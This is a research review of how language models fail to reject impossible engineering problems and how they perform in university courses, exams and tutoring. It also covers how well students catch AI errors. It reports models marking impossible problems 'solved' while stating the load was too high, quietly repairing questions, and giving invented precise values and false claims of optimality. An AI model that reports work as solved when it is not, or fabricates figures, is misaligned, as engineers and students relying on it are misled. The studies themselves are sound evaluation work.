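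A direct instruction to check the problem first had a similar effect. On nine of the pairs, five Claude models had rejected 18 of 45 impossible versions without help. They rejected 43 with the instruction alone and 43 with the new record alone, and neither change caused a false alarm. But the runs took place at different times, which matters because Opus 5's results changed between runs. With the ordinary prompt, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three early runs, then only 12 in another run about a day after the study began. It still solved almost all the valid versions. Anthropic may have changed the model it was serving, or Opus 5 may vary more than the first three runs showed. In either case, a score of 23 out of 30 does not reliably predict what the next user will get.

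### Setting problems at a known distance from the limit

A model might miss a flaw because it cannot calculate the limit precisely enough to see that the problem breaks it. To test this, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, set the load or speed at a chosen margin from the limit:

m = d/c − 1

Here c is the true limit and d is the value in the problem. The problem is solvable when the margin is negative and impossible when it is positive. The study covers 4,860 calls to 12 models on two of the earlier problem types, the two-span beam and the turbine disk.

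One of the beams has a 4.5 m span with a 340 kN load 1.8 m from one end and 2.7 m from the other. Its steel cannot resist a bending moment above 213.4 kN·m. Where the moment reaches that value the steel yields and the beam turns as if on a hinge. Three such hinges, one at each end of the span and one under the load, let the span fold. The load that causes this is

2 × 213.4 × 4.5 / (1.8 × 2.7) = 395.2 kN

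or 1.162 times the 340 kN in the problem, so c = 1.162. The problem asks about a load factor of d = 1.511, which gives m = 1.511/1.162 − 1 = 0.30. The load is 30% beyond collapse.

The new design also fixed a weakness in the first study, where the altered value alone was enough to separate all the impossible versions from the valid ones for four of the five problem types. In the second study, the load or speed alone predicted whether a problem was impossible no better than chance.

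The main test had 20 impossible and 20 valid beam problems, and 18 of each for disks. In ten separate questions, five on beams and five on disks, each model had to calculate only the limit. An answer counted as correct if its error was less than half the margin in the original problem. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | Valid problems solved (of 38) | False alarms (of 38) | Limits correct (of 10) |
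|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 18 | 37 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 34 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 36 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 10 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rejected every impossible problem in this set. Gemini 4 Argon's beam score was low because it gave no answer to 15 of the 20 impossible beam problems, usually after running out of time, and a missing answer did not count as a rejection. Opus 5 solved every valid problem and calculated every limit correctly, but accepted 19 of the 20 impossible beams.

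### Why did capable models accept impossible beams?

Poor calculation does not fully explain the failures. No model's typical error on the limit questions exceeded 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload. However, those questions were asked in separate calls about designs close to the limit, so they do not show what a model calculated in any particular failure. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed impossible beams more often than impossible disks, although Yang and Wang had expected the beam limit to be easier to calculate. Giving Opus 5 a tool for running Python code made no detectable difference. In 22 of the 28 impossible problems it accepted with the tool, its own code printed a limit below the load or speed in the problem.

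Rounding is a better justification for accepting small overloads. An engineer would not normally call a load impossible for being 0.3% too high when the yield stress is rounded. Yang and Wang checked this by shifting the inputs within their rounding ranges. Every impossible beam with a margin of 3% or less could become possible, while those with margins of 10% and 30% stayed impossible in every combination they tried. Opus 5 accepted seven of the eight beams with these larger margins.

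The beam problems were also ambiguous because they did not state which cross-section governs at the middle support, where the beam changes from one section to another. Under standard theory, the weaker section governs there. If the stronger section governed, 14 of the 20 impossible beams would become solvable. The two solvers could not have exposed the ambiguity, since both applied the same rule.

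Opus 5's other answers suggest that it could apply the rule. It used the weaker section on all 19 valid beams where the choice of section affected the result, but the stronger section on 11 of the 19 impossible beams it accepted. It also accepted five of the six beams that are impossible with either section, although it stated in all five replies that the load was too high.

Yang and Wang then repeated the test on the 20 impossible beams, this time spelling out the rule and stating that the data were exact. Opus 5 rejected five, compared with none with the original wording in the same period. It no longer used the stronger section in the 15 it accepted, but in 13 of them it wrote that the load was impossible and still reported "solved". The ambiguity therefore explains some of the failures, but not most.

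The choice of section fits a fourth explanation, that the model repairs the question to be helpful. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted and answered 74 impossible problems in the main test. In 29 of these replies, the answers fit an altered beam or disk that made the problem solvable. Another 27, all from the two Opus models, gave a limit below the stated value or said explicitly that the problem exceeded the limit. The remaining 18 showed no sign of either, so repair cannot explain all the replies.

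A text-matching rule sorted these replies, and GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample without seeing the rule's labels. The two agreed on 83 of 94 replies. Among replies that stated the problem was impossible, they agreed on 32 of 38 (84%), just short of the 85% that Yang and Wang had required in advance. In the other six, GPT-6.1 Sol also labeled the reply as stating a violation but differed from the rule on which limit the model had used. As in the first study, no human checked the labels.

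The answer format discouraged models from rejecting the impossible problems. Each beam problem asked for four quantities, and only the last, the bending moment left after loading and unloading the beam, depended on the impossible load. A single status covered all four, so a model had to discard three good answers to reject the problem. The prompt also told models to use "cannot solve" only if they could not give a valid answer. When Yang and Wang reworded this to cover any quantity without a valid value, Opus 5's rejections rose from 3 to 10 of 20. Giving each quantity its own status raised them to 14, although this further increase could be due to chance. None of the formats caused a false alarm.

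Two further tests gave evidence against the idea that Opus 5 missed flaws because rejecting a design would discard its good answers. If that were the reason, it should have rejected fewer beams when rejection would discard more good answers. On a new set of 20 impossible beams, it rejected 14 when the impossible quantity was the only one requested and 18 when rejection would also discard three good answers. On the disks, where rejection would discard only one good answer, separate statuses should have helped little, but they recovered four of the five flaws that Opus 5 had missed. On later designs, separate statuses gave no consistent benefit over the reworded instruction. The format clearly affects what a model reports, but the reason is still unknown.

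Penalizing wrong answers, which could discourage guessing on factual questions, had mixed results. The prompt offered 1 point for a correct answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve". Under this scoring, both Opus models rejected all 18 impossible disk problems and no valid ones, but Opus 5 still rejected only 7 of the 20 impossible beam problems. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, became so cautious that it rejected 16 of 20 valid beam problems.

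### Asking only whether the design is possible

Yang and Wang got their clearest result by asking a simpler question. They wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible. They declared the data exact and spelled out the support rule. In some calls they asked for full answers, and in others they asked only whether the beam could carry the load without collapsing or the disk could reach the speed without bursting.

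When asked only about feasibility, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, including some beams just 0.03% beyond the limit, and accepted all 40 valid ones. When asked for full answers under the reworded instruction, it accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested only on the beams. It rejected all 20 impossible beams when asked about feasibility, including six that it accepted when asked for full answers. Even with no misses on 40 impossible designs, a model's true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

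GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, had rejected at least half of the 20 valid disks whenever it had to give full answers. When asked only whether the disks were feasible, it rejected none of the valid ones and identified 14 of the 20 impossible ones.

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could therefore assess the feasibility of designs that they accepted in full answers. They may not have done so during the full calculation, because the feasibility question was a separate call that pointed directly to the limit. However, 10 of the 21 replies in which Opus 5 accepted an impossible design included a statement that the load or speed was too high, which is direct evidence that it sometimes assessed feasibility during the calculation. Gemini's replies accepting impossible designs contained no such statement, so its failures may have a different cause.

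Yang and Wang suggest asking a feasibility question before requesting full answers, but they have not yet tested that sequence. The user would also need to know which limit is in doubt, and someone who does not suspect the gauge will not ask about it. The general instruction to check the problem first is therefore more practical, though it carries some risk of false alarms.

### False premises in mathematics, medicine and code

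Researchers had found similar failures outside engineering. Yang and Wang cite tests by Li and colleagues in which models seldom objected to a false premise unless told to check for one. They also cite mathematics problems that other teams had made unanswerable or misleading, and work by Griot and colleagues on altered medical questions. They cite another medical study, by Chen and colleagues, in which models complied with illogical requests that they could recognize as wrong. Some refused more often when the prompt explicitly allowed refusal, which resembles the effect of offering "flawed" as a status. The engineering pairs add a physical proof that each flawed problem is impossible, and a valid version that tests whether the model can solve the problem without the flaw.

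Missing information causes the same problem as contradictory information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that leading models answered solvable questions well but abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. Reinforcement learning made a model better at detecting missing information and at abstaining, but the model still sometimes gave a definite answer after detecting that information was missing.

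Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used impossible questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined because cotangent is cosine divided by sine and the sine of −540° is zero. In models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, they found a pattern in the internal numbers that separated answerable from impossible questions before the model began its answer. Strengthening this pattern made the models more likely to treat a question as invalid, and weakening it made them less likely to do so, while random changes had no such effect. The pattern was almost unrelated to the one that triggers refusals of harmful requests.

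Du and Hu conclude that these models detect the impossibility but do not use it in deciding whether to decline. This explanation fits Opus 5's replies, although nobody has looked for the same pattern in that model. It also takes far more calculation to recognise that a problem is impossible when a beam is loaded 10% beyond collapse than when a cotangent is undefined.

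## Trials in engineering courses and exams

A course trial produces a grade for the model that is easy to compare with a class average. The grade does not directly measure reliability, because it averages over many tasks and often includes credit for a good method that ends in a wrong answer.

### The EPFL question bank

An early large study came from EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. In *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from 50 science and engineering courses and put them to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind the paid and free versions of ChatGPT. They asked each question in eight ways, from the bare question to prompts that told the model to criticise and revise its answer, but they did not repeat identical prompts.

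GPT-4 scored 65.8% and GPT-3.5 scored 52.2% when the researchers took each model's majority answer across eight prompts. With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 would have passed 89% of the courses on their multiple-choice questions and 77% on their open questions. At least one of GPT-4's eight answers was correct for 85.1% of the questions, so for many questions, whether it answered correctly depended on the prompt.

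The majority score is less realistic for open questions than for multiple choice. With multiple choice, a student can count which letter comes up most often. For open questions, Borges and colleagues took the most common grade among the eight answers, which a student cannot do without a grader. They also left out projects and any question that needed a diagram, two large parts of an engineering degree.

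### A whole control systems course

For *The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025), Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik gave ChatGPT about 115 pieces of work, including the projects, from AE 353, a third-year aerospace course at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The course teaches control systems, such as autopilots, which use measurements to correct a machine's behaviour. The researchers ran the test in autumn 2024 with the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4.

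The researchers imitated a student who wants a grade with as little work as possible. They entered tasks as screenshots, as text with simplified mathematical notation, or after pasting in the relevant lecture notes. They also compared a single attempt with several. On homework, the course's online platform immediately showed whether an answer was right, and they included that feedback in the next prompt. On exams, they asked ChatGPT to verify its mathematics. They ran each question three times and submitted the answers without correcting them.

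The platform graded the homework and part of the final exam automatically. The midterms required written working and allowed partial credit. Each project combined Python code with a technical report. The paper does not mention hiding the source of the written work from graders.

| Type of work | ChatGPT, with lecture notes | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
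| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

Both totals correspond to a B and are consistent with weights of 20% for homework, 50% for exams and 30% for projects. With those weights, ChatGPT's project scores lowered its total by 5 points relative to the class average, and its exam scores raised it by 2.5. Its grade therefore depends heavily on how this one course weights the work. If projects had counted for 60% and the other weights had shrunk in proportion, ChatGPT's total would have been about 75%, against 83% for the class.

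The 82.24% also came from the method that took the most work of the three. On numerical homework questions, ChatGPT scored 82.4% when given a screenshot and one attempt, and 89.3% when given lecture notes and feedback. On the final exam, it scored 97.4% on the automatically graded part, which reused homework questions with new variants, and 86.5% on the written part.

ChatGPT's wording varied over the three runs, but its scores hardly changed, although stable totals can hide different errors.

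ChatGPT's weaknesses were clearest in the design projects, where it scored 58.5% for code and 65.8% for reports. Its programs usually did the basic job, but they failed when several parts had to work together, handled errors badly and relied on brute force. The reports described methods and results fairly well but gave weak reasons for design choices. They also used advanced concepts from outside the course and gave very precise numbers with no justification. Puthumanaillam and colleagues label such numbers "hallucinated precise values" in a sample answer. A reader could easily assume from the extra digits that the values had been calculated or measured. The paper does not report how often these values appeared or how many marks ChatGPT lost for them.

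### Later models on shorter assignments

The same Illinois project then tested six models on 24 assignments from courses in introductory programming, numerical methods and algorithms. *Low Effort, High Grades?* (Chen, Eggl and colleagues, 2026) reports overall scores from 93.1% for GPT-4o to 98.5% for GPT-5-Thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-Instant scored in between.

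All six models earned full marks on the four programming tasks, and five did so on the four multiple-choice questions. On four long algorithm-design questions, every model averaged above 96%. The twelve short conceptual questions in numerical methods were harder, and scores ranged from 86.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 96.7% for GPT-5-Thinking. Typical errors were faulty mathematical reasoning, misused methods from outside the course and inconsistent explanations. Most models did about as well with screenshots as with text, although GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misread equations or numbers.

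These scores are much higher than ChatGPT's in AE 353, but the difference cannot be entirely due to newer models, because GPT-4o was already available during that trial and scored 93.1% on the new set. The new set contained no open-ended projects, so the results do not show whether later models have overcome the weaknesses in design work. The set was also small, and Chen and colleagues report no repeated runs. They describe the study as preliminary and plan to evaluate complete courses over several semesters.

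In *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, Lepp and Kaimre (2026) tested five systems, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the tests and exam tasks from a programming course at the University of Tartu in Estonia. They graded only the first response to each task. All five systems beat the average student, and scores on most assessments were higher than a year earlier. Some of the same kinds of error remained, especially on questions about how classes of objects relate to one another.

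### How partial credit hides a wrong answer

Suppose an exam uses the 4 m beam from the earlier example, with a load of 10 kN at mid-span. It awards 4 marks for the support forces, 3 for the maximum bending moment and 3 for the section modulus, which measures how well a beam's cross-section resists bending. The steel can carry a stress of up to 160 MPa. The correct maximum moment is 10 kN·m, which requires a section modulus of 62.5 cm³.

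A model that uses PL/8 gets a moment of 5 kN·m and therefore a section modulus of 31.25 cm³. It earns 4 marks for the support forces and none for the moment. If the grader checks the last step using the model's incorrect moment, that step earns all 3 marks. The answer then passes comfortably with 7 out of 10, even though the chosen beam would carry twice the permitted stress. An answer that flagged the formula as uncertain would have received the same mark.

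*Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how teaching assistants often gave some credit for a serious attempt with a wrong final answer. When a student carried a wrong value into a later part but used the right method there, the assistants typically gave full credit for that part.

In April 2025, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 a three-problem thermodynamics exam that 90 students at RPTU Kaiserslautern, a German university, had just taken (*Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, 2025). o3 scored above 90%, better than every student, and 58% of the students failed. Its three runs hardly differed. However, most points are for analysing the problem and for setting up and combining equations, so a student could in principle earn an A without calculating any numbers. The paper's abstract states that o3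 solved every problem correctly, but the main text records a major mistake in the third problem. The result is strong evidence that o3 could set up thermodynamics problems, but weaker evidence that an engineer could rely on its numbers.

Ding, Soldà and colleagues (2025) submitted solutions by GPT-4o and o1-preview to eight exercises in an algorithms course at ETH Zurich (*Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading*). GPT-4o narrowly failed both take-home exams, while o1-preview passed them with 62% and 92%. The graders commented on unjustified claims but did not always deduct points for them, because the marking scheme did not require it. The graders also found that disproving a confident, well-organised but invalid argument took much longer than verifying a correct one.

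The 65.8% score at EPFL is an average that includes partial credit, not the share of questions that GPT-4 answered fully correctly. GPT-4 graded the open answers on a four-step scale of 1, 0.66, 0.33 or 0 points. Of the answers that human graders called incorrect, GPT-4 rated 74% "mostly incorrect", which earned 0.33 points instead of 0. Average grades from humans and GPT-4 differed by only 2.75% over 11 courses, but by 26% in one of them.

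Partial credit is reasonable for students, since an exam should show what they understand and one early slip should not lose them all the marks. All-or-nothing marking can also distort results. In the Tartu course, a program that does not compile scores zero, even if the fault is a single missing symbol. Trials would be more informative if they reported the share of correct final answers alongside the mark.

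### Repeated runs and blind grading

The main strength of these trials is that instructors wrote the tasks for teaching, without models in mind, and the grading follows the standards students face. The trials differ in how many attempts the model had and in what the graders knew.

| Trial | Attempts at each task | Did graders know the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Borges and colleagues | Eight different prompts | GPT-4 graded open answers; human checkers did not know which model wrote them |
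| Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Three runs | Not reported for written work |
| Chen and colleagues | No repeats reported | Hidden for the conceptual questions |
| Loubet and colleagues | Three runs | Not reported |
| Ding and colleagues | Best of three | Hidden |

A grader who knows that a model wrote an answer may look harder for mistakes or may be too impressed by fluent text. To hide the source, Ding and colleagues removed repeated questions and excess headings from the models' solutions, and only one grader became suspicious. For *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025), researchers transcribed AI answers to eight first-year exams at a British university and had examiners mark them among the students' scripts.

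The ETH trial submitted the best of three attempts, which overstates the marks of a student who asks only once or cannot tell which attempt is best. However, the marks from 2024 probably underestimate what a student could get today, because the leading models of late 2026 solve nearly all the problems in a statics benchmark.

### Power engineering from GPT-4 to o3

Individual solutions show how errors have changed more clearly than marks do. Talkington and Molzahn (2025), in *VArsity*, used ChatGPT in ECE 4320, a power systems course at Georgia Tech. They tested GPT-4 on two problems in autumn 2023 and o1 on a third in spring 2025, then gave all three to o3. They present one solution for each and report no repeated runs.

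Two of the problems concern power factor correction. In an alternating-current circuit, real power P does useful work, while reactive power Q flows back and forth between source and load. The power factor, P/√(P² + Q²), equals 1 when the source handles no reactive power. In the 2025 problem, a load uses 50 W of real power, and its reactive demand varies between −36 and 60 VAr (the unit of reactive power). The designer can add a fixed inductor, which raises the reactive demand on the source, and a capacitor with a switch, which lowers it when connected. The aim is to maximize the worst power factor.

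o1 chose components that cancel the reactive power exactly at the two extremes, −36 and 60. Halfway between them, at 12, the source has to handle 48 VAr, and the power factor falls to 50/√(50² + 48²) = 0.72. A better design cancels the reactive power at −12 and 36. The source then never handles more than 24 VAr, and the power factor stays above 0.90.

Most of o1's arithmetic was correct, given its choice of where to cancel. But it misstated the worst case of its own design and clearly hallucinated when it asserted that no better result was possible with one inductor and one capacitor.

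GPT-4's solution to the 2023 version had about a dozen significant errors, including a value a thousand times too large. o3 solved both power factor problems essentially correctly, and for one it wrote Python code to search through possible circuit values. On the third problem, about the equations for power flows in a network, it started well but then made many computational errors, much as GPT-4 had.

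o1's main mistake was also one that a student could make. One student solved the problem before looking at o1's solution, got the same wrong answer and did not know how to proceed. Talkington and Molzahn had written the problem themselves, so o1 could not have copied a student's faulty solution to it from its training data. They warn that instructors may be unable to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a chatbot or from a student's own misunderstanding. The evidence for this likeness is thin, however, because it rests mainly on one problem and one student's account.

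### Could students find the errors?

In their exams, students in ECE 4320 had to identify, explain and correct the errors in ChatGPT's solution. In 2025, 11 of 30 students found all three errors in o1's solution, 5 found two, 7 found one and 7 found none. Eight gave a fully correct solution, and another 7 came close. These students knew that the solution contained errors, but someone using a chatbot for homework doesn't know whether its solution does.

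In the 2023 class, 21 of 28 students (75%) found all or nearly all of GPT-4's mistakes, whereas 37% of the later class found all three of o1's. The classes differed less in how many students could give a fully correct solution, with 10 students (36%) in 2023 and 27% in the later class. This fits the idea that o1's errors were harder to see, but the classes and problems differed, and finding "nearly all" of a dozen errors is a looser standard than finding all three.

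In a pilot at Penn State Brandywine, *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) tested 24 students with exams that mixed ordinary problems with solutions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 to critique. Students averaged 21.2 out of 25 on the critiques and 19.1 on the ordinary problems. Claude included many of the errors on Rape's instructions, and students could earn partial credit for their reasoning. They scored lower on the critique than on the ordinary problem in only one of eight topics, where Claude's solution had fundamental flaws. Only about 12 students answered each version of a question, so this result may be due to chance.

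### One take-home problem, many answers

In autumn 2025, instructors at the University of Texas at San Antonio asked students in three mechanical engineering courses to give a problem to an AI tool of their choice and report its answer. Most of those who named a tool had used ChatGPT or Gemini. Karimi, Manteufel and Finol (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Out-of-Class Assessments Amid Widespread Use of AI*, compared the answers with their own solutions.

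| Quantity | Correct answer | Range of reported answers | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final temperature in a steam tank | 568.89 °C | 400 to 808 °C | 8 of 25 |
| Relative humidity after a compressor | 1.6% | 0.11% to 38% | 82% |
| Power the compressor needs | 249 kW | 54.7 to 859 kW | about 60% |
| Entropy production in the compressor | 0.368 kW/K | 0.077 to 243 kW/K | about 65% |
| Heat radiated to a V-shaped part | 169 kW/m | 1.04 to 281 kW/m | none |

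Either 68 or 69 students answered each part of the compressor problem, and 25 took part in the survey with the radiation problem. The spread in answers shows what can happen when a class gives one problem to many chatbots, but it is not a strict measure of reproducibility, because tools and prompts differed and students may have copied answers incorrectly.

Many answers to the radiation problem were near 110 kW/m, probably because the tools left out the opening of the part being heated. In the problem, a furnace at 1,000 K heats a long V-shaped part at 300 K. The two sides of the V and its opening are each 1 m wide. Each square metre exposed to the furnace gains about 56.2 kW. The two outer faces and the opening, through which heat reaches the inner faces, total 3 m² per metre of length, so the part gains 169 kW/m. Without the opening, the result is 112 kW/m. If the tools did make this error,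 different students received the same wrong answer and would have been reassured when they compared notes.

Only 4 of 26 students trusted the answer to the tank problem, and only 3 of 25 trusted the answer to the radiation problem. Another 6 trusted the process or parts of the radiation solution but not necessarily the final result. When the instructors tried the tank problem on the free version of ChatGPT, it calculated the masses of steam correctly and set out the procedure, but its response included a caveat that a full numerical answer would be difficult without software for steam properties. A partial answer with that caveat is more useful to a student than an invented temperature.

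### Why a passing model can be an unreliable tutor

Many students use AI to learn as well as to get answers. In the course with the tank problem, 24 of the 25 students who answered the question said they had used it to understand concepts. A model's exam mark does not measure how well it tutors, which requires explaining each step correctly and responding to the student's mistakes.

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) 24x7 Tutor*, Nikolic, Vu and colleagues (2026) compared four AI tutors at the University of Wollongong in Australia in the second half of 2024. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Wolfram GPT (which adds a mathematics engine) and Khan Academy's Tutor Me GPT on 35 topics from seven engineering and mathematics subjects. For each topic, a research assistant played two students, one who answered half the tutor's questions correctly and one who always answered wrongly. Each combination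 of tutor, topic and student was tested once, for a total of 280 sessions of at least 20 minutes each.

The assistants rated accuracy from 0 to 4. A session scored 4 with no errors, 3 with one minor error, 2 with a few minor errors, and 1 or 0 with serious errors. The researchers wanted at least 3 before recommending a tool. Nearly all scores in electrical engineering reached that level, but most in mechanical engineering did not. The tools calculated the pressure drop in a water pipe correctly in only 3 of 8 cases.

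In another session, GPT gave a formula for gas turbine efficiency that used temperatures in place of pressures. For air at a pressure ratio of 10, the correct formula gives an efficiency of 48%. Using the corresponding temperature ratio instead would give about 17%. A student new to the topic could follow every step and learn the wrong formula.

The tools scored much higher for teaching than for getting the mechanical engineering right. The lowest average score for the tutoring experience was 2.97 out of 4, although this rating was subjective. A common fault was that a tool completed the remaining steps itself after the student had done the first. The assistants were experts who knew they were testing AI, so the study does not show whether real students would have noticed the errors. The models are also two years old, and Nikolic and colleagues describe their results as a worst case.

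Even if a model answers 90% of questions correctly, roughly ChatGPT's homework score in AE 353, a student who asks ten independent questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Students are also likely to ask about problems they find hard, and in the EPFL study GPT-4 did worse on questions that instructors rated harder. In a pilot for the Wollongong study, GPT-4 made fewer errors when the student gave correct answers, so the students who most needed help were likely to get less accurate tutoring.

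## Studies of students who receive wrong answers

A wrong answer does much less damage if the student notices the mistake, and how often students notice depends heavily on the task. In one study, engineering students caught 92% of the wrong solutions to basic physics questions. In another, students using ChatGPT on Olympiad problems gave a bad rating to less than a third of its wrong answers.

### Thirty-eight students and four solutions

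After asking GPT-5.1 a set of physics questions 100 times each, Deutsch and Oca surveyed 38 engineering students online. Each student saw four multiple-choice questions, two on mechanics and two on electricity and magnetism. Each question came with a GPT-5.1 solution that chose an option and gave a brief reason. Without using AI tools, the students had to decide whether the solution was correct and rate their confidence on a three-point scale.

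| Question | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correctly | Students who misjudged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 36 | 2 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 34 | 4 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgments (7.9%) and rejected a correct one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). Deutsch and Oca write in their results that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones, but in their discussion they write the opposite. The counts support the discussion, since students rejected 92.1% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 78.9% of the correct ones.

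Most of that difference comes from the second question on electricity and magnetism, which accounts for 12 of the 16 wrongful rejections. Four students rejected the other correct solution, the same number as accepted the wrong solution in electricity and magnetism. The survey is therefore weak evidence that engineering students are generally too suspicious of AI.

Two wrong solutions are also too few to estimate a general acceptance rate. If the survey had included a third that half the students accepted, the rate would have risen from 7.9% to 22%. The result does show that most of these students could catch two particular errors. Asking GPT-5.1 again would probably not have exposed those errors, because it had given the same wrong letter in most of its repeated runs on both questions.

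Students who used AI more often scored lower, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.364 (p = .025) on a scale from −1 to 1. The score, which Deutsch and Oca call "hallucination detection accuracy", is the number of correct judgments about four solutions, two of which contained no hallucination. Students made 22 mistakes, and in 16 of them they rejected a correct solution. Frequent users may therefore have been more suspicious than the others rather than more gullible. The paper does not report the correlation separately for right and wrong solutions.

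### Programmers who could check, and still missed errors

An older experiment with programmers had a much worse result. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, collected ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, and 52% of its answers contained incorrect information. That error rate is now out of date, but the team also tested whether people could recognise the errors.

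Eleven students and one software engineer each had 20 minutes for up to eight questions. For each question, they rated two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a human. They could search the web and run the code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They still failed to recognise 39% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

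All twelve participants ran code from at least one answer, so they did try to check. But they averaged about five questions each, which left roughly two minutes per answer. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking required running a program or reading long documentation.

### Unreflected acceptance in physics

Students also accepted many wrong answers to hard physics problems. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 39 students, most of them in physics or engineering, 30 minutes to work on four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Twenty-seven could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and twelve could use a search engine. The title refers to students accepting an answer without examining it.

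The ChatGPT group averaged 1.04 points out of 12, and the search group averaged 1.83. Twelve of the 27 ChatGPT users scored zero. The ChatGPT group took 62% of its final answers from the chatbot and pasted the question in for 42% of its prompts. Only 4% of search queries were pasted questions, perhaps because people tend to type keywords into a search box.

Students could rate each ChatGPT reply as good, neutral or bad. They rated 47% as good, while two physicists judged only about 22% to be correct. Krupp and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 57% and explain it as students wrongly approving more than half of all ChatGPT's answers, which cannot be right if students approved of only 47%. Their other figures imply that students approved of about 35% to 38% of the wrong answers, depending on how one counts the neutral ratings. Students rated at most 31% of the wrong answers as bad,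 and the rest of those they did not approve as neutral.

The researchers deliberately chose problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly, and they concede that the problems may have been too difficult. The experiment therefore shows how students coped with a tool that was wrong most of the time, but not what happens when errors are rare. The comparison with the search engine is also loose, because nine of the twelve students in that group took part online.

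A later study from the German Physics Olympiad used a more accurate system. Maus, Kieser and colleagues (2025), in *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design*, used GPT-4o to comment on participants' own solutions. To reduce errors, the researchers gave the model a list of the concepts, formulas and steps that a good solution to each problem should contain. The feedback still contained at least one error in 13 of 64 cases. Twice, the model told students that a correct solution was wrong because they had drawn their axes in an unusual way.

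Thirty-six students rated the feedback on the most popular problem. On a five-point scale of apparent correctness, correct feedback averaged 4.3 and incorrect feedback 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. Comments were optional, so others may have noticed errors without mentioning them, but the ratings give no sign that many did, even though these students had entered a physics competition.

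### What could explain the different results?

The Duke students knew to look for hallucinations because, before they saw any solutions, they were asked how confident they were in detecting them. Judging the solutions was also their only task. The students in Krupp and colleagues' study were trying to solve hard problems under a time limit, and rating the replies was optional.

People who are told to judge an answer can still miss its errors, however. Kabir and colleagues asked participants to rate correctness and encouraged them to verify the answers, but the participants missed two-fifths of the wrong ones. In the Georgia Tech exam, students knew that o1's solution contained errors, yet 7 of 30 found none of the three.

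Difficulty probably matters more. A student who can solve a multiple-choice question can easily check an AI solution by comparing its answer with their own. The Duke questions came from tests of basic concepts, and the students had taken or were taking at least one of the relevant courses. On an Olympiad problem, most students had no answer of their own to compare. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) cites a similar pattern among medical trainees, who detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy overall and 44.2% in complex cases.

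Prior knowledge should help for the same reason, but the evidence is mixed. In Krupp and colleagues' study, ChatGPT users who did better on a physics pretest also solved the problems better. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with the topic and missed errors, although half of their twelve participants blamed a lack of expertise for the errors they missed. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have failed to detect a real link.

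The answers also differed in length. Duke's students read a letter and a brief reason, while the ChatGPT answers in the Stack Overflow study averaged 266 tokens, or very roughly 200 words. The studies differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed, but a controlled experiment has tested length and tone.

### Longer explanations raise trust

For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recruited 301 US adults, most of whom lacked expertise in the questions' subjects. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

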